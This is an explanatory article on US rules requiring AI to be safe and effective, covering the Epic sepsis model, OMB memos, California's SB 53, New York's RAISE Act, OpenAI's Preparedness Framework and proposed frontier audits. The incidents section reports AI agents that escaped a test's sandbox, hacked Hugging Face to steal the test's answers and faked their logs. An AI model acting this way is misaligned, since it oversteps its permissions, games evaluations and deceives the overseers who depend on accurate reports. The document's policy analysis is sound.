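# Requiring AI systems to be safe and effective: independent evaluation and published safety protocols

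## What it means to require safe and effective AI

Requiring artificial intelligence to be "safe and effective" means that the organisations that build or use it must test a system before people depend on it, monitor it afterwards, let someone other than its maker check the results, and tell the public how they handle serious risks. Makers of medicines, cars and medical devices have faced comparable demands for decades. In AI, the idea first took hold for ordinary software that scores patients, job applicants or benefit claims. Most recent law instead covers the largest general-purpose models, and much of the debate is about how well the idea applies to them.

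The best-known American statement of the idea is the first principle of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022 after a year of public consultation. The *Blueprint* covers any automated system, however simple, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Its other four principles deal with discrimination, privacy, notice and the chance to reach a human being. The paper had no legal force, and the office stated in a disclaimer that it was "non-binding" and gave nobody a right to enforce in court.

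The text is now in an online archive of the Biden White House, labelled as historical material. Much of the same programme survives as instructions to federal agencies. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and in 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, issued a memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OMB replaced the memorandum that April, but the think tank Brookings, in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), judged that the replacement kept most of the safeguards intact.

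### What the principle asks for

The White House lists its steps in roughly the order a developer would reach them, starting with consultation. Before introducing or substantially changing a system, the developer should consult the people it will affect and experts in the field where it will be used. The developer should record their concerns and reconsider the design in light of them. Companies may keep this consultation confidential before a product launch.

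Tests before deployment should match the conditions of use as closely as possible, so a new site may need a new test. The tests should cover the people who operate the system as well as the software. The system must perform at least as well as the procedure it would replace, often human judgement, both before launch and for as long as it runs.

Besides testing how well a system performs, developers should identify the harm it could cause, including harm to people who don't use it and harm from deliberate misuse. They should put the most effort into the most serious risks. If a system turns out to endanger people as a side effect, nobody should use it until the developer has dealt with the danger.

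Monitoring continues after launch because conditions change. Patients differ from one year to the next, staff turn over, and vendors update their software. The White House wants checks on whether a system's predictions came true, "not just a human operator's determination of their accuracy". It also wants a way to return to an earlier version that worked.

Independent evaluators can include researchers, journalists, ethics boards, inspectors general and auditors. Developers should give them timely, unfiltered access to the version that is ready to deploy, and should not be able to cut off that access without a reasonable and verified justification. Regular reports in plain language should present the results, including error rates for each demographic group and the independent evaluators' findings. The results should be public "whenever possible", which gives developers considerable discretion.

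Finally, testing must be able to lead to a decision not to deploy a system, and monitoring to a decision to withdraw it. Otherwise, the other steps are a formality. The White House leaves these decisions to the organisation that builds or uses the system. It asks only that the people responsible there be senior enough to order a rollback promptly, and it names no outside body that could intervene if they don't.

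### Safe, effective, and for what use

An AI system is effective if it does what its maker claims, and safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm, either in that use or when people use it for something else. A system can meet one requirement and fail the other, as two of the White House's examples show. A device for finding lost belongings worked as designed, but stalkers used it to follow their victims. A company's AI cameras in delivery vans failed at their job by marking drivers down when other cars cut them off, and drivers lost bonuses as a result.

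"Safe" and "effective" mean little until someone states what the AI system will be used for. A score that helps a hospital review last year's records may be useless for warning a nurse tonight. A developer can show effectiveness for the intended use alone, but for safety the White House also includes unintended uses that the developer could have foreseen. Demonstrating safety is therefore more open-ended, because the list of foreseeable misuses has no natural end.

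It also matters whether the test covers a model or a system. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the replacement memorandum of April 2025, usually known by its number, M-25-21, defines an AI model as a component that produces outputs from inputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques, and an AI system as the whole application or tool that runs on it. In a hospital, for example, the model turns a patient's record into a number. The system also includes the threshold at which that number triggers an alert and the screen that displays the alert, and its performance in use depends on whether a nurse acts on it. Two hospitals can therefore run the same model but have systems that perform quite differently.

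This scheme is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The developer of a large language model can test the model, but customers will build systems on it that the developer never sees and use them for purposes the developer did not list. "Effective for its intended use" then has no single meaning, so rules for such models focus on safety, especially severe risks, rather than on whether the product works.

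### Who checks, and what counts as an audit

An evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a developer's specific claim is true, for instance that it ran a given test on the version it released. An audit is a structured outside examination that uses non-public information, verifies claims, and judges systems and practices against a stated standard. An audit needs this standard because without one, an examiner can report findings but can't determine whether the developer passed or failed.

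A safety protocol is a document in which a developer sets out how it identifies, tests for and limits serious risks. US state laws call it a "frontier AI framework". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. An evaluator can measure a model without a protocol, but an auditor will often use the protocol as part of the standard for the audit and check whether the company followed it.

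Who evaluates an AI system matters as much as how they evaluate it. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a tie to the developer, for example as a customer or a contracted consultant. A third-party assessor is independent of the developer and has no stake in the result. The distinction between second and third party is less clear when an outside auditor is paid by the company it examines.

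### A worked case: predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital software, released a model in 2018 to warn of it. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The White House lists the model as an example of what its first principle should prevent.

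Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan, retrospectively tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

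By subtraction, the model caught 843 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms, so roughly one alert in eight was correct. It caught 33% of the cases, while alerting on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18%. The model did better than chance, but by less than a hospital would expect from the developer's figures. A warning could have helped only the 183 people with sepsis, 7% of the cases, who triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

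Epic had calculated correctly, as Singh acknowledged, but it and the Michigan team had measured different things. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team's test was more relevant to a tool meant to give early warning. It used a clinical definition closer to the one used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that arrived after a clinician had acted.

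Several of the Blueprint's steps would have caught this problem. The most direct is an often overlooked provision on data, in which the White House asks developers to scrutinise the validity of whatever outcome a model learns to predict. A reviewer following it would have asked, before any hospital switched the model on, whether a billing code was a fair stand-in for sepsis. Testing in real conditions at each hospital would have exposed the weak discrimination, and comparison with existing practice would have revealed the figure of 183. Monitoring against actual outcomes would have found the gap later, after some months of bad alerts. Another round of the developer's own testing would probably have found nothing, since it would have used the same definition of sepsis.

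Outside evaluation caught the problem three years after release. The evaluators were not pure third parties, since Michigan's hospitals were Epic customers and used the model themselves. But they had an interest in getting an accurate answer, and they had the patient records to get one.

Results from a single hospital system are weak evidence about a product used at hundreds. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Some hospitals may therefore have had roughly the tool that Epic described. The spread strengthens the case for local testing, because no hospital could have known from Epic's marketing where in that range it fell.

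Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and this time they matched or exceeded Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 at all but one site. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, most alerts were still false alarms, and only 13% to 26% were correct. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could have got very different results from the same model.

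In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the old version, by Epic's count. Outside evaluation had exposed the problem and a better product had followed, but each customer had to take the initiative to stop using the old one.

### Where the requirement binds

The US government has made much of the principle compulsory for its own use of AI. M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to services, or health and safety. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to adopt seven minimum practices for each high-impact use or stop that use. Three of the practices concern people more than software: operator training, human oversight, and a way for people harmed by a decision to appeal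 it. The table compares the other requirements with the Blueprint's steps.

| Step in the Blueprint | What OMB requires for high-impact federal AI |
|---|---|
| Consultation | A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Pre-deployment testing | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes; agencies without access to the model must query the service or send the vendor test data |
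| Risk identification and mitigation | A written impact assessment, with the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to find adverse effects |
| Independent evaluation | A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in development |
| Public reporting | A yearly inventory of AI uses, and summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use is not high-impact |
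| Not deploying, or withdrawing | A duty to discontinue any use that does not comply |

The duty to discontinue is stronger than anything in the Blueprint. The independent evaluation requirement is weaker, because someone in the same agency can do the evaluation. OMB also exempts limited pilots and national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that compliance would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

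When the deadline came, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported uneven compliance among the 28 agencies its reporters contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired or rolled back four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any uses that fell short of the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Homeland Security and Justice had not posted updates.

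Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 in the 2025 inventories, and found that over 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about risk. Agencies compiled most of those entries before the deadline. They may have run tests even where they left fields blank, but an outsider could not tell.

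Much now depends on whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. The Biden-era rules also covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found that most of the riskier uses kept their status, but agencies had downgraded 32. In more than half of those cases, agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, said it is much easier to tell whether an AI tool is part of a decision at all than whether it is the principal basis.

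The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, has since leaned towards the narrow reading. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports the office's advice that AI for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact, provided an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. The office's defenders can point to agencies that were so cautious they treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will plainly influence who gets the job.

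The sepsis case suggests that Anex-Ries has the stronger argument. OMB presumes that AI for assessing patients' risk is high-impact, so its rules would presumptively cover a sepsis model in a veterans' hospital. An agency might still argue that the model is exempt because a clinician decides what to do about each alert. But clinicians were also in charge when hospitals used Epic's first model, and it still missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed staff with false alarms. Human review does not make a model more accurate, and reviewers can only discount its bad scores if someone has measured how inaccurate it is.

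Homeland Security has gone further. Its revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer can lift even a ban indefinitely, without outside review and without telling Congress or the public. Waivers must remain consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still hold for high-impact uses, but that will depend on officials policing their own department.

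M-25-21 appears to have no successor. OMB's list of memoranda through June 2026 contains none, and the personnel office was still interpreting M-25-21 in August. A separate memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds terms to contracts for large language models but does not change the minimum practices.

### Four positions

None of these federal rules requires a private developer to test a model before selling it to the public. People in the debate disagree about how much testing the law should require, especially for frontier models, and who should make the final decision, but few object to testing itself.

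Some would require companies to publish their safety protocols and hold them accountable for departing from them, as the state laws on frontier developers do. Others doubt that a company's own account is reliable unless someone checks it, and want mandatory audits by independent evaluators, which Illinois has now legislated. A third group wants the government to test the most capable models itself and have the power to stop a release. Opponents of these mandates would keep testing voluntary, because they think the science is too immature to write into law or that mandates would hinder innovation too much.

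## The case for making companies publish their safety protocols

AI companies began publishing safety protocols in September 2023, before any law required them to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Supporters of compulsory publication want every large developer to be required to publish a protocol, though each company would still decide what its protocol contains.

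### How California settled on publication

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required annual outside audits of the leading developers and a "kill switch" for their models. That month Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the results in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill.

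Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments lack information about AI models because developers hold most of it and the industry has no settled habit of disclosing it. The science of evaluating AI is also immature, so detailed technical rules would have little evidence behind them. The group therefore recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Its policies would generate evidence through published safety practices, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, for example, and companies' claims would be independently checked.

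Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around these recommendations in July 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. The legislature borrowed much of the report's language. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as three key instruments of transparency. The legislature copied that sentence into its findings but left out third-party evaluations, and the law relies mostly on trusting companies rather than verifying what they report.

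New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law.

Developers were split over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that powerful AI was developing too quickly to wait for one. OpenAI opposed it. Both companies now treat publication as a minimum. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules that "go beyond transparency", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Later, in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models had escaped a test and hacked another company,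 as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### What supporters expect from it

The simplest argument is that publication can make a company's safety commitments legally binding. In the first version of its protocol, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. No AI law would have penalised the company for breaking that commitment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the protocols they publish under the law, and the state can sue those that don't. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the law an attempt to convert "years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability".

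Publication also lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one changes its protocol. METR's comparison would have been impossible if the twelve companies had kept their protocols private. When Google DeepMind revised its protocol in April 2026, an independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, noted that the company had begun to track some risks at an earlier stage and had raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. Both changes were improvements, and a competitor's staff or a legislator could now ask why other companies had not made them.

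Safeguards cost money and can delay a release, so a company that adopts them alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Senator Scott Wiener emphasized competition when he said SB 53 would write companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Companies worry about this too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

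But requiring companies to publish relieves only some of this pressure, because a less careful rival can lawfully publish a weak protocol and keep its cost advantage. The argument works only if customers, employees or legislators react to what they read.

The remaining argument, probably the strongest, is about timing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law lets them act now and learn from the results. Under SB 53, for example, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to redefine which models and developers the law covers.

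Some of the people behind that report have ties to the industry. Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 study, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless write that the law should not be the final step, and that California needs stronger independent evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

### Inside a protocol

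Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 2025, shows what a published safety protocol contains. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets new legal requirements, and said there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's framework is about severe harm, which the company defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

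| Capability | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
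| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI first checks whether a model has crossed a threshold by running automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous capability. It can then do what it calls deep dives, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model or having outside evaluators run laboratory studies. The tests are supposed to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of the model, so OpenAI may use a version trained not to refuse harmful requests. The framework does not commit the company to particular tests or pass marks. OpenAI reports which tests it chose in the system card it publishes with each model.

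When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must secure its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. If the rating is for biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate for that level.

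OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Nobody outside the company has a vote. Amendments to the framework go through the same process, and OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year.

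One clause reflects the pressure that Wiener described. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

In August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". Because the framework was public, anyone could look up what "critical" meant and what the April 2025 text required at that level, and could ask whether OpenAI was doing it.

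### What the two laws require

The table compares California's statute, from AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), with New York's amended text, from the State Senate (*An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
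| Safety protocol | Must describe the company's approach to ten topics | Must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | None |
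| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who sues for violations | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The ten topics include how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. For each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An existing system card can meet this requirement if it contains the required information. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses and restrictions.

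Both laws are narrow. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a largely unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model that escapes control. Epic's sepsis model would fall outside both laws. But the legal threshold is much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so a developer cannot use its own definition of catastrophe to decide what the law covers.

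#### Incidents

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still, as a case in its first year showed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test had gained unauthorised access to the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a technology company, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Mission Local reported that a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the episode "did not meet the threshold".

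Under the statute, theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth looks closer to what happened, and covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the deception must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether it did.

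A law meant to gather early evidence did not require a report of the most informative incident of the year. New York's law uses the same four definitions, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference. The public learned about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. This weakens the evidence-gathering argument for the current laws, but legislators could fix the definition and keep the approach.

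#### Redactions and confidential reports

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. "Necessary" is a stricter test than the *Blueprint*'s "whenever possible", but neither law requires developers to get redactions approved in advance. The five-year rule mainly helps an Attorney General who already has a reason to investigate. Opponents of mandates question whether the laws protect trade secrets well enough.

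Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests in both states. CalMatters (2025) noted that California officials may share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, but may remove material that companies call trade secrets. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

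#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on how they are handling a complaint. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

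These protections are strong, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. "Illusion" seems too strong, since safety staff are the people most likely to know that a company has ignored its protocol. But the state depends heavily on tips, and a narrower group will supply fewer of them.

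#### Penalties and enforcement

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, which has $500 million in revenue, and is trivial for the largest developers unless violations accumulate. New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, but the 2026 amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but faces no civil penalty under either law if it fails to do so.

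New York has set up more oversight than California. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew the registration every two years and pay for the office's work. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration had opened and that the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The new office can also write rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements. California gave no agency comparable power over what protocols contain.

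### Does the law reward vague promises?

A company that is liable for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer writes that three outside biologists will test every new model before release, and another writes that it will carry out appropriate testing. If neither uses outside biologists, only the first has broken the law. The duty to comply thus makes specific promises legally riskier, and SB 53 does little to offset that risk. While the bill was pending, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Bommasani and colleagues had wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for disclosure, so the legislature created part of this problem by not following its experts' advice.

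Supporters can answer that the laws penalise false statements as well as broken promises. They bar a large developer from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its protocol, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban is useful against a company that claims to have run tests it never ran, but not against vague wording such as "appropriate testing", which is not specific enough to be false.

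Supporters can also answer that publication lets outsiders see when a protocol is vague. OpenAI said its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework set stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism was possible only because the text was public. The ten required topics also help, because a company cannot omit a subject it would rather avoid. A company that materially weakens its protocol must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

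Still, a critic can only embarrass a company, and some companies will accept that. A company can also keep two documents, one as a legal filing and one as an operating manual. OpenAI said in May 2026 that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and that its new Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". Such a split is reasonable because the two documents have different readers, but it may leave a company's most ambitious promises outside the duty to comply. An Attorney General could argue that SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework broadly enough to include both documents.

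The objection is therefore stronger against California's law than against publication in general. New York requires detail, and its new office can demand more information if companies give too little. If the office uses that power, companies should find it harder to keep their protocols vague. If it doesn't, the two laws will work in much the same way.

Even if companies made precise promises, the state would still have to find out whether they had kept them. SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The law leaves the Attorney General to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

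## The case for compulsory independent audits

An outsider with access to a developer's internal records could answer the question that Bauer-Kahan could not. Supporters of compulsory audits want the law to make every large developer give an outsider this access at regular intervals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the outsider would do. Its contributors work at more than two dozen organisations, some of which, such as METR and Apollo Research, evaluate AI models and could gain work from an audit requirement.

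### Why publication is not enough

A developer has good reasons to keep some safety information secret. If it published exactly how its filters recognise a request for help with a biological weapon, people would use the description to get past them. A detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help a thief. State laws permit redactions for this reason, but readers then have to trust the company on some of the points that matter most. An auditor can read the full version under a duty of confidentiality and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books. Brundage and colleagues expect confidential information to become more important, partly because developers may keep some dangerous models for internal use, where no outsider can test them.

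Much of what developers publish is hard to interpret because system cards often leave out the conditions of a test. A low score for hacking ability may mean that the model can't hack, or that the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. Most readers can't tell which, but a specialist who can rerun the test can find out.

Developers also have a conflict of interest when they decide whether their own models are safe enough to sell, because they earn money from the sales. Their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Self-assessment can also fail without such pressure, as it did when Epic relied on a poor definition of sepsis. Outsiders are more likely to question such assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test models, have found problems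 in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

Those tests show that outside scrutiny is useful, but not that it has to be compulsory, since the developers had agreed to them. The argument for compulsion is that a company that pays for an audit can lose ground to a rival that makes the same safety claims without checking them, because customers cannot tell the two apart. Developers also control most of the terms of evaluation today. Most outside evaluators get only the access that any customer has. Those who get more usually work under private contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes.

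But legislation is only one way to create demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments write audits into their purchasing rules and settle whether insurance covers AI risks, so that customers and insurers ask for them. Makers of consumer goods already pay Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, to certify their products because buyers avoid uncertified ones. If enough buyers of AI did the same, a mandate would add little. At the end of 2025, however, only a few developers regularly took part in outside assessments.

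### What an auditor would look at

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model for cyberattacks or fraud. The second is unintended behaviour, which ranges from an AI agent deleting important files to a model escaping human control. The third is information security, which covers the theft of model weights or users' data and sabotage of the models. The fourth is "emergent social phenomena", which are harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

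Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, and found that the list covered every incident in which a frontier system had caused significant harm. They focused on harm they could link directly to a company's conduct and left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills from letting AI do the work.

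The list covers more than the state laws on frontier models do. According to the paper, California's and New York's laws cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour in part, and emergent social phenomena not at all. An auditor who checked only compliance with those laws would have no reason to ask whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves.

The audits would also examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of its developer. A developer may run many models at once, including internal ones with fewer safeguards than its well-behaved public products. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and an audit of the company's public products could easily have missed the break-in. A model's behaviour can also change when the developer connects a new tool or loosens a filter, even if the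 model stays the same. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out as an agent that splits the task into small steps.

Security has a similar problem. A company may protect its public service well but leave its research servers exposed, and a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the public service's safeguards. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

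Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews can show who really makes decisions and whether staff cut corners.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks testing a chatbot and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence a finding deserves. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

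| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off; selected documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
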